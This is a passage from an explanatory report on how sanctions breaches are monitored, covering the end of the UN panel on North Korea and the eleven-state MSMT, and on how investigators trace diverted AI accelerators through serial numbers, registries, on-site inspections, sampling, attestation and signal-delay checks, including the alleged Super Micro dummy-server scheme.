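A more serious weakness is that the whole panel never adopted the report. Its members, who usually included a Russian and a Chinese expert, would normally have had to agree on the text before it went into the panel's next public report, due in August or September 2024, but by then the panel no longer existed. The document became public only through a leak. A United Nations record of a Security Council meeting shows that the American delegate referred to Reuters when he cited the inspection, although the experts had written their report for the Council's own committee.

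### How one vote ended the panel

The panel had monitored the sanctions since 2009, but it needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel's work ended on 30 April. The sanctions have no expiry date and still bind every state. Russia could end the monitoring with its own veto, but lifting the sanctions would have required nine votes in the Council and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

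Russia had an obvious interest in doing so, because the panel was already investigating North Korean arms deliveries to Russia and had covered them in its last published report. Two months after the panel closed, CAR's director, Jonah Leff, gave the Council the kind of technical briefing the panel might have given. ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine* reports that CAR had by then inspected three more missiles of the same kind, from strikes on Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia. Nebenzia said it was "absolutely false" that Russia was using North Korean missiles.

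The sanctions committee still exists, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains, but it no longer has a panel to investigate for it. The committee amended one entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

### Eleven governments instead of a panel

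In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), accuses both countries of violating the embargo. It does not attach the conditions that the three UN experts had attached to their statement about Russia.

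The report puts the deliveries in 2024 at no fewer than 100 ballistic missiles and up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition. It attributes both figures to an unnamed "MSMT participating state". The Open Source Centre, a research group, used public information to estimate that Russian ships carried 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. This estimate is lower despite covering a longer period, which may be partly because it counts fewer types of ammunition. Readers cannot check what explains the rest of the gap without knowing how the unnamed government arrived at its number.

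The evidence on the missiles is easier to check because the MSMT took it from CAR, which provided photographs. For the UN experts' inspection in Kyiv, the MSMT had to cite press reports.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) published its second report, on cybercrime and IT workers, in October 2025. Its third, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, followed in September 2026. Before publishing the third report, the team notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, much as a UN panel would. The team acknowledges that it can't independently verify all of the media reports it uses.

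UN panels also rely on information from governments, but their members are independent experts who report to a committee on which Russia and China sit. The MSMT's members are governments that oppose North Korea, and several of them arm Ukraine. They can share intelligence, and Russia cannot veto their work. But no Council resolution asks other states to answer the team's questions, and a government friendly with Russia can dismiss its reports as the opinion of eleven rivals. North Korea has called the team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

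That objection is about who reports the purchase, but the ban on buying North Korean arms binds Russia whoever reports it, and 20 bolts around a disc are the same evidence in an MSMT report as in a UN one. However, a UN panel could propose names for the UN sanctions list, which every state has to enforce. In late October 2026, the eleven governments and the EU cited the MSMT's findings in a joint statement and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A trading company in a country that has not adopted those sanctions has no duty to follow them.

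## Tracing an AI accelerator found where it should not be

An investigator who finds an AI accelerator in the wrong country could start much as Conflict Armament Research (CAR) does with a voltage converter, by reading the markings and asking the manufacturer who bought it. This should be easier with an accelerator, because it costs tens of thousands of dollars, has its own serial number, unlike many missile parts, and comes from one of a few companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD. Getting to see one is much harder, because a smuggled accelerator usually sits in a guarded building whose owner wants to keep it, whereas missile wreckage lands in the country that wants to investigate it.

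### The numbers on a board and inside it

In the most powerful servers, each processor sits with its memory on a module. Eight modules plug into one baseboard, which goes into the server's chassis. Companies number the parts at each level separately, so one machine has many identifiers.

| Identifier | Where it is | Who could match it to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Marking on the chip | printed, underneath the cooler | Nvidia, often only to a batch |
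| Serial number of the module | label, and stored electronically | Nvidia and the server builder |
| Device ID (UUID) | electronic only | whoever logged it while the chip was running |
| Serial number of the server | label on the chassis, and stored electronically | server builder and later sellers |

Nvidia's management program, nvidia-smi, displays a module's serial number and device ID, so anybody with a login to the server can copy them without opening the case. An employee with a grudge could collect the numbers of a whole cluster in minutes. Comparing the electronic serial number with the one on the module's label can also help detect tampering. A smuggler can replace a label in seconds, but changing the electronic copy takes much more skill, so a mismatch would suggest that somebody had swapped the label.

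A screenshot of such a number is weak evidence, since anyone can edit a screenshot. Even a genuine number identifies the board, not where it is. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by radio, makes this point about identity schemes in general. To prove where the board was, an investigator needs somebody who saw it there.

### A board in Shenzhen

Nvidia sells some accelerators directly to the companies that will use them, and others through server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), there are only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They supply a much larger number of small resellers around the world, and a trace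 is most likely to run into difficulty at these resellers.

In this hypothetical case, every company except Nvidia is invented. In October 2026 a witness photographs an Nvidia H200 module on a workbench in Shenzhen, and the serial number is readable. The investigator writes to Nvidia, then to each company that the replies identify.

| Holder | Record that continues the trace | What could break the trace |
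|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | shipment of this module to the builder Varnholt, February 2025 | a label copied from another module |
| Varnholt, server builder in Taiwan | build record linking the module to a server, and the invoice for that server | the module left as a spare part |
| Quenby, distributor | delivery record with the server's serial number | Quenby recorded only "64 servers" |
| Tamsel, reseller in Singapore | invoice, air waybill and end-user statement | Tamsel has closed or refuses to answer |
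| Ostrel, declared user in Malaysia | warehouse receipt and inventory log | Ostrel kept no log, or a false one |

Nvidia's record identifies the module, but Quenby and Tamsel sold complete servers and may never have seen the module's number. The trace therefore depends on Varnholt's build record, which links the module to a particular server. If Varnholt did not keep one, the investigator knows only that the module went into one of perhaps thousands of servers.

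Repairs can also mislead the investigator. Suppose a module failed at a data centre in Japan, Varnholt replaced it, and a contractor who should have scrapped the old one sold it to a dealer. The serial number would lead to the data centre, which did nothing wrong. The investigator should therefore ask each company about returns and replacements as well as sales.

Invoices cause a different problem, because the buyer's address may not be where the goods went. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The rest of what Nvidia billed to companies there never entered the country. An investigator who followed only Tamsel's invoice might look for the servers in Singapore, but the air waybill would show they were flown to Malaysia.

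If all five companies answer, Ostrel is the last known holder, and no record explains how the module got from Malaysia to Shenzhen. This resembles the North Korean case, where the trace stopped at Chinese wholesalers, except that Ostrel had declared it would use the servers itself. The 64 servers contain 512 modules, and if Ostrel says that all 512 are in its racks, the photograph from Shenzhen contradicts it. A theft or a botched repair could explain one missing module, but it would be very hard to find an innocent explanation for fifty.

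Nvidia probably can't tell from its own records whether a customer like Ostrel still has its servers. In late 2024, Nvidia reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in South-East Asia still had their servers (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025).

### Was this model licensed for this buyer on this date?

Until recently, finding an H200 in China was close to proof that somebody had broken American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, presumed it would refuse any licence for such a sale. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

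Under the rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well over the limit.

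| Transaction | Position under the American rules on AI chips |
|---|---|
| A100 sold to an ordinary Chinese company in 2021 | no licence needed |
| H200 sold to the same company in 2024 | licence needed, presumption of refusal |
| H200 exported from the United States to it in March 2026 | licence needed, decided case by case |
| H200 re-exported to it from Malaysia in March 2026 | licence needed, presumption of refusal |
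| B200 exported to it in March 2026 | licence needed, presumption of refusal |

Case-by-case review has many conditions. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers and limit remote access. A US laboratory must test the chips before export, though it may test only a sample from each batch.

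The route can therefore be useful evidence. An H200 that reached China under the new policy should have an American export record, because the policy covers only exports from the United States. If Nvidia's files show that the module in Shenzhen went from Taiwan to Singapore and Malaysia, the new policy could not have covered it. The laboratory's files would help less, because a lab that tests only a sample has no reason to list every serial number.

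A licence does not prove that a particular board was shipped under it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records from a House of Representatives committee showing that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

The first deliveries went to China's ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, August 2026). American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan,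 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

These sales make a sighting weaker evidence of smuggling. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. If smugglers had brought in another 40,000, an H200 picked at random in China would have only a one in three chance of having been smuggled. A photograph from November 2025 would be much stronger evidence than one from November 2026, because in November 2025 BIS had not yet approved any of the licences in the committee's records. The photograph in the hypothetical case dates from October 2026, so the investigator needs the sales records to show that the board was not sold under a licence.

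Whether an export needs a licence also depends on who owns the buyer. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance dated 31 May that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates. If Ostrel's parent company were in Shanghai, delivering the servers to Malaysia would have required a licence even if they never left the country.

If Ostrel was Malaysian-owned, the sale in 2025 was probably lawful, and the breach came when somebody sent the module on to China without a licence. The same sale would now need a licence. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters have to report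 transactions that use the exception. This will give BIS better records of new deliveries, but it won't help trace servers shipped to those countries earlier.

Responsibility is again harder to establish than the route. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and Varnholt are liable for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it. Ignoring warning signs does not protect either company, because "red flags" in a transaction create a duty to ask questions. American law also applies to the foreign companies that resell the chips. BIS can fine these companies by itself, but the Justice Department usually needs another country to extradite a trader before it can put the trader on trial.

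### Servers that customs officers and police have found

Malaysian customs officers have had the best publicly known chances to read serial numbers. On 15 October 2026 they found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipping documents described the cargo as electronic components, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another through Malaysia, and the shipment required a permit. Customs linked it to a network behind at least five cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total.

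In June, customs had seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, declared as "computer components", at the same airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). That is about 735,000 ringgit per server, compared with 1.65 million in October. The October cargo may have contained newer accelerators, or more of them, but price alone is not enough to identify the model.

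If each of the 30 servers holds eight modules, customs could send the manufacturer 240 module serial numbers, as well as those on the chassis, but it has not announced a trace. Officials have not named the chip maker, the recipient, or the countries of origin and destination, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). Malaysian officials may not need the whole ownership chain, because re-exporting the servers without a permit is an offence under Malaysian law whoever the buyer is. American prosecutors would need to know much more about the servers' origin and destination.

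Singapore's main case also rests on alleged false statements. Prosecutors have charged several executives and companies over servers bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the accused allegedly told these suppliers that companies in the Aperia Group would be the end users, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the investigation began with an anonymous tip rather than the recovery of a chip.

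In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, a director of Superphi. Superphi and another company allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Prosecutors allege that the servers are the proceeds of fraud by Aperia, so they have to show that Aperia lied about who would use the servers, but not that any of them reached China. Emails and order forms are better evidence of such a lie than serial numbers.

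In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but that investigators did not know for certain whether they had stayed there (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). Police struggled to get information in a related investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore whose servers took a similar route. They wanted to check the companies' declarations against records in the countries the servers had come from and gone to, and asked Super Micro for information. The Ministry's *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that Super Micro's cooperation was limited and that repeated requests to American authorities since July 2025 had brought little help. Super Micro says it did cooperate (Prior, 2026, *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's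 (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims*).

The Singaporean police have no jurisdiction over a server builder in California. If they had the serial numbers of Megaspeed's servers, they could ask Malaysia to look for those machines. Without the numbers, an inspector in a Malaysian data centre can count servers but can't tell whether they are the ones the police are looking for.

Singapore's digital minister said that both governments have since promised to keep talking, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, alleging that it had diverted advanced chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating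 Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). BIS can blacklist a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American interests, so the listing is not a court finding that Megaspeed diverted the chips.

### Repair shops and drones

Serial numbers are also visible in repair shops. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing advanced Nvidia accelerators, mostly H100s and A100s, and that one of them repaired up to 500 a month. A technician there handles more boards than a foreign investigator is likely to see. But the shops depend on customers who do not want attention, and the technician would take a considerable risk by copying the numbers for a foreign government.

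Dealers also post photographs of second-hand boards, which can give an investigator a serial number to ask about. But the dealer may have covered the label or borrowed the picture from somebody else, and such a photograph has the same weakness as a picture of a rifle on social media. An old board may also never have been diverted, since a Chinese company could legally have bought an A100 in 2021 and sold it five years later.

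Weapons investigators have already found Nvidia hardware in wreckage. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U attack drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computing module, installed in a Chinese-made minicomputer. The module can process camera images on board, which helps a drone find targets without an operator. It is far less powerful than an H100 and falls below the thresholds in American AI chip rules, though other rules restrict its sale to Russia.

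As with the Austrian sensor in the servo drive, an investigator tracing the Jetson would mainly need the sales records of the Chinese company that built the minicomputer. The find is good evidence that Nvidia hardware reached a Russian weapon. It is almost no help in judging whether the large accelerators used to train AI models are reaching Russia, because Jetson modules are cheap, small and sold to hobbyists and robot makers around the world.

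### How American prosecutors have built their cases

Rajaraman and colleagues describe two criminal cases in California. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending controlled Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, starting in October 2022. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million in servers went to China through the same two countries, with false end-user papers. According to the paper, investigators in both cases worked out the route from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards.

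Payment records can expose a false buyer, which a serial number can't do. If a company in Singapore is supposedly buying the chips but the money comes from China, the prosecutor has reason to doubt the paperwork before anyone has found a chip. Messages can also show what the seller knew. In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors cited messages on the defendants' phones about routing chips through Malaysia to avoid the controls.

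Rajaraman and colleagues do not mention serial numbers in their account of these cases. Prosecutors may still have used them, since a serial number is the obvious way to show a jury that a seized board is the one listed on an invoice. But the investigators evidently did not need to find a board in China and trace it back, as CAR would with a missile.

Smugglers seem to regard labels as a risk. In a Texas case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors said workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "Sandkyan". In the case against three people linked to Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the defendants put serial-number labels on dummy servers. A trace request based on a false label would fail or lead to the wrong company, though the electronic number inside a relabelled board would presumably still be correct.

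### A registry of chips

The hypothetical trace needed answers from five companies. A chip registry would let an investigator look up the module's number and see at once that Ostrel was its registered owner. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a directory of chip owners in 2023 as part of a system for checking compliance with rules on training large AI models. Nvidia would enter each accelerator when it left the factory, and every seller would record the new owner and location.

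The United States already has parts of such a system. Exporters file the quantities they ship and the names of the recipients, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but those filings show what a company has received over time, not what it still has. Ordinary buyers do not have to keep inventory logs, but data centres that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year. BIS could require the same logs from other buyers.

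Dishonest owners can leave sales out, so the registry would be accurate mostly for honest companies unless the registered owner stayed liable for every board until it recorded a sale. With that liability, Tamsel would have a reason to register Ostrel as the new owner, and Ostrel would have to explain why a module registered to it was in Shenzhen.

The direct cost looks manageable. Suppose the registry covered 5 million accelerators, each changed hands three times, and every entry took a clerk two minutes. That is 500,000 hours of work, or $25 million at $50 an hour. This is less than 0.02 per cent of the accelerators' value, which would be $150 billion at $30,000 each. Keeping the database secure and checking its entries would cost more. BIS already struggles to enforce the present rules with its small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald favour methods in which private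 companies and auditors do much of the work.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The registry would show how much computing power each company had and where, information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to have. Cloud companies treat such details as trade secrets, and some of the data centres serve armed forces. BIS could reduce the risk by storing only the country and the owner's name while an auditor held the exact address, but inspectors would then have less information. A registry limited to exported accelerators would also contain fewer secrets than one covering every data centre in the United States.

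The hardest problem is getting other states to cooperate. The United States claims jurisdiction over the chip abroad, but BIS would need access to foreign companies' files to check their registry entries. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs states that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", though it prosecutes fraud. China has even less reason to help the United States find out which Chinese companies bought smuggled chips. Investigators using the registry would therefore tend to lose track of a board when it left the last cooperating country, much as they do now with trace requests, but they would reach that point in minutes instead of months.

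### No panel to report to

Even tracing an H200 to Shenzhen with certainty could not lead to a finding like the one against Iran, because no Security Council resolution obliges Malaysia or China to keep the chip from reaching a Chinese company. The United States is enforcing its own law, so its prosecutors take the evidence to an American court or BIS adds a company to a blacklist. No independent international body checks the photographs, asks the accused state for its account and publishes its findings.

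An American accusation of chip diversion is easier to dismiss because the United States wrote the rules, collects the evidence and competes with China in AI. Other governments may still believe the evidence. A group of friendly governments could publish joint findings, as the eleven states that monitor North Korea do, but those states can cite UN resolutions that bind every country. The Security Council is unlikely to adopt a resolution restricting AI chips for China, which has a veto.

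North Korea is an exception, because Resolution 2397 of 2017 bans supplying it with machinery and electrical equipment, under tariff headings that include computers. An accelerator made in 2024 and found in Pyongyang would therefore be evidence of a breach of UN sanctions, regardless of American law. But the UN panel that would have investigated closed in April 2024.

### Using the chips without moving them

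A Chinese company can also rent accelerators in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. The boards stay at their declared location, with the right serial numbers, so nobody has diverted any hardware. A search for missing boards would find nothing wrong, even if the company used all of them to train a model that the export controls were meant to hinder.

The United States began to restrict such arrangements in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the new rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is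 a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 servers of eight. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by spreading the chips over several buildings.

The rule also covers a change of use after delivery. If Ostrel bought its servers for Malaysian customers and later wanted to rent 800 H200s to a company in Shanghai, it could need a licence even though no server had moved. Data centres that already provide that much computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, so operators may well challenge them.

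To prove a breach of the remote-access rule, investigators would have to show who the customer was, who owned it, how much computing power it used and what the seller knew. Serial numbers would only help them count the chips, so they would also look for contracts, payments and usage logs. Even then, the customer could hide behind a shell company.

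## Checking whether AI accelerators are still where they were declared

An investigator can also show diversion without finding a chip in China, by visiting the place where its owner said it would be and asking to see it. Suppose Ostrel, the invented Malaysian buyer, declared that its 64 servers would stay in its data centre. If it can produce only 40, the other 24 have gone somewhere it did not declare. The UN panel on Yemen had no such evidence when Iran said its forces still had the telescopic sights that Belarus had sold it.

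An empty rack is poor evidence of where the servers went. They could be in China, at a repair company, in Ostrel's other building or in the hands of a thief. Ostrel should have paperwork for the innocent explanations, such as a repair order or a police report. If it has none, BIS has a good reason to refuse its next licence. A prosecutor would still need shipping records or messages to prove an illegal export to China.

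### From the inventory list to the rack

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an on-site inspection could work. Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, its end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of the chips' arrival. It also names the people who will guide the inspectors. The inspectors compare the inventory with the numbers reported to BIS, choose a random sample of devices and read their serial numbers. They photograph the equipment with a time and location stamp and report any discrepancies.

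The result depends on who wrote the list. If Ostrel sold 24 servers and deleted them from its inventory, every server left on the list will be in its rack. The inspectors therefore need the serial numbers from the original seller's records, in this case Varnholt's build records and invoices. The export filings BIS holds are not detailed enough to replace those records.

Even without a list, inspectors can check whether a site has room for the accelerators its owner bought. If a company has bought thousands and its building can hold only a few hundred, most of them must be somewhere else. Inspectors can also check the site's electricity supply. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so Ostrel's 64 servers would need about 640 kilowatts, plus cooling. A site with a 200-kilowatt connection could not be running them all.

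Visits take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. An auditor can also direct the company's employees by live video, telling them which rack to open or asking them to hold up a code. This takes less staff time, but the company controls the camera, and software can now generate convincing video of a data centre in real time.

### The Super Micro indictment

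In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with defeating this kind of inspection. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The following account is the prosecution's, and no court has tested it at trial.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang got executives at a South-East Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in plain boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly sent this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

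The buyer was supposed to have the servers in storage. To satisfy Super Micro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Super Micro audited one such warehouse in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection, which Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, dates to December 2025.

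The alleged deception went beyond the labels. According to Nonproarchive, the compliance team put shipments on hold as the orders grew, and Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that the buyer would appear to have enough data-centre space. If that is true, the suspects influenced the choice of inspector and could also have defeated the check on the building's size.

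EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. The Justice Department's statement does not contain this number. The number is compatible with "thousands" of dummies, but some of the servers the auditors recorded could have been real.

Even taken at face value, the count of 2,107 servers is well short of the number the company bought. At an assumed price of $300,000 to $500,000 per server, $2.5 billion would pay for 5,000 to 8,300. The auditors may have counted only one of several sites, and some purchases may have come later. If neither explains the gap, comparing the count with the invoices would have exposed a problem, however good the replicas were.

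In December 2024, press reports had already described smugglers getting through Super Micro's checks by copying serial numbers from servers they had bought onto other machines. An inspector arriving in August 2025 therefore had reason to distrust the serial number stickers on servers.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. In August the trial was set for March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*), but EconoTimes reported in December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May.

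Super Micro is not a defendant and calls itself a victim. Gerut reports that an inquiry led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company published few details of the findings. It had received a grand jury subpoena in June.

### How many servers to check

Inspectors can rarely examine every server, so they need to know how likely a sample is to reveal a problem. Let *f* be the share of the declared servers that are missing and have a substitute in their place. Let *d* be the chance that checking a substitute exposes it, and *n* the number of servers checked. A randomly chosen server is a substitute with probability *f*, so one check exposes a substitute with probability *fd*. All *n* checks fail to do so with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. The chance of exposing at least one is therefore

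P = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

| Share missing (*f*) | Chance that a check exposes a substitute (*d*) | Servers checked (*n*) | Chance of exposing at least one (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 59 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 59 | 45% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 299 | 95% |
| 1% | 1 | 59 | 45% |
| 5% | 0 | any number | 0% |

An inspector who can expose only one substitute in five needs 299 checks to match 59 perfect ones. If the inspector only reads labels and the labels are convincing, *d* is close to zero and a bigger sample is useless. The alleged events of August 2025 come close to this case, because auditors could count 2,107 servers without exposing any dummies. Switching on ten randomly chosen servers would have been a far better test than counting them all.

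The formula holds for a large stock. In a small one, each check noticeably reduces the number of servers that could still be substitutes, so fewer checks are enough. If three of Ostrel's 64 servers were substitutes, 40 perfect checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with the 63 checks given by the formula.

The choice also has to be random. If Ostrel decides which racks to open, it will open the ones with real servers in them, and P is zero again. Advance notice also lowers P, though by less, because it gives the owner time to bring in substitutes or borrow real servers from another site.

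The checks must also succeed or fail independently of one another. Suppose *d* is 0.2 because one inspector in five brings the equipment to recognise a replica, and the other four would miss every one. If a single inspector does all 59 checks, P falls from 45 per cent to 0.2 × 95, or 19 per cent. This case is probably closer to reality, because replicas from one workshop have the same faults.

If each check is reliable, random sampling easily finds large diversions but can miss small ones. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China. If an inspector had visited a site that was supposed to hold all 130 and checked four at random without error, the chance of finding at least one missing would have been 97 per cent. But if a site with 2,107 servers has lost 1 per cent, or 21 servers with perhaps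 168 accelerators, a random sample of 59 servers will include none of the missing ones more often than not.

### Attestation of a running chip

An inspector can identify a dummy with a perfect label by testing whether it does what a working accelerator does. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key. In attestation, the inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica without the key cannot produce a valid signature, and a recording of an earlier reply fails because the number is new each time.

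Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first, then confirming them by attestation. Attestation raises *d* to nearly 1 for a non-working replica, so 59 tests would be enough to detect a 5 per cent loss with 95 per cent probability. It also exposes a cheap chip carrying a good chip's label, provided the manufacturer has recorded which key belongs to which serial number.

The chips already have the feature, so attestation mostly requires inspectors' time, though Avellar and Grunewald consider it slower and more resource-intensive than reading labels. It also requires deeper access. Somebody has to install the server, connect power and let the inspector run a program on it, which a cloud company with confidential customers may resist. Servers still in boxes can't be checked this way, so at a warehouse the inspector would have to insist on having some unpacked and set up.

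A valid signature proves which chip produced it, but not where that chip was. A dummy in Malaysia could relay the inspector's challenge over the internet to the real accelerator in Shenzhen and return its response. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network and plugging in directly. Attestation also doesn't show who has been using the chip, so it can't detect a Chinese company renting it remotely.

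### Returning a chip within 48 hours

BIS could also require owners to send in chips for inspection. Under this proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a chip registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

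Random returns would require owners to remove working accelerators from their servers, but owners already remove those that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. They argue that the returns would add only a small fraction to that rate.

Whether this is right depends on what BIS is sampling. To detect a 5 per cent loss at Ostrel alone, BIS would have to recall about 55 of the company's 512 accelerators, whereas Ostrel would normally replace two or three a year. If BIS drew 59 from all the accelerators in Malaysia, the burden on each owner would be tiny, but it would be testing for a 5 per cent loss across the whole country. A single dishonest company could divert all its accelerators and still have a good chance that none of them would be drawn.

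The proposal does not include an overall cost estimate. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, because an owner could send a replica or a different chip with the right label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could also keep spare chips to lend to owners while theirs are away. The proposal requires a registry and owners who comply, but not access to the data centre. A foreign government may object to embassies ordering its companies to send in their chips.

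A smuggler might also be able to bring one accelerator back from China before the deadline. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so two days might be enough if the smuggler still had influence over the Chinese buyer. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records show where it collected the parcel, but the smuggler could hand the parcel over in Malaysia after the flight. Doing this repeatedly would be difficult. If 5 per cent of the chips were in China, a draw of 59 would include about three of them, each in a different server and perhaps with a different owner. A chip returned on time was probably nearby when the letter arrived, but it may be sent to China the following week.

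### Estimating location from signal delay

Attestation can also give an estimate of distance if the inspector measures how long the reply takes. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

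distance ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres

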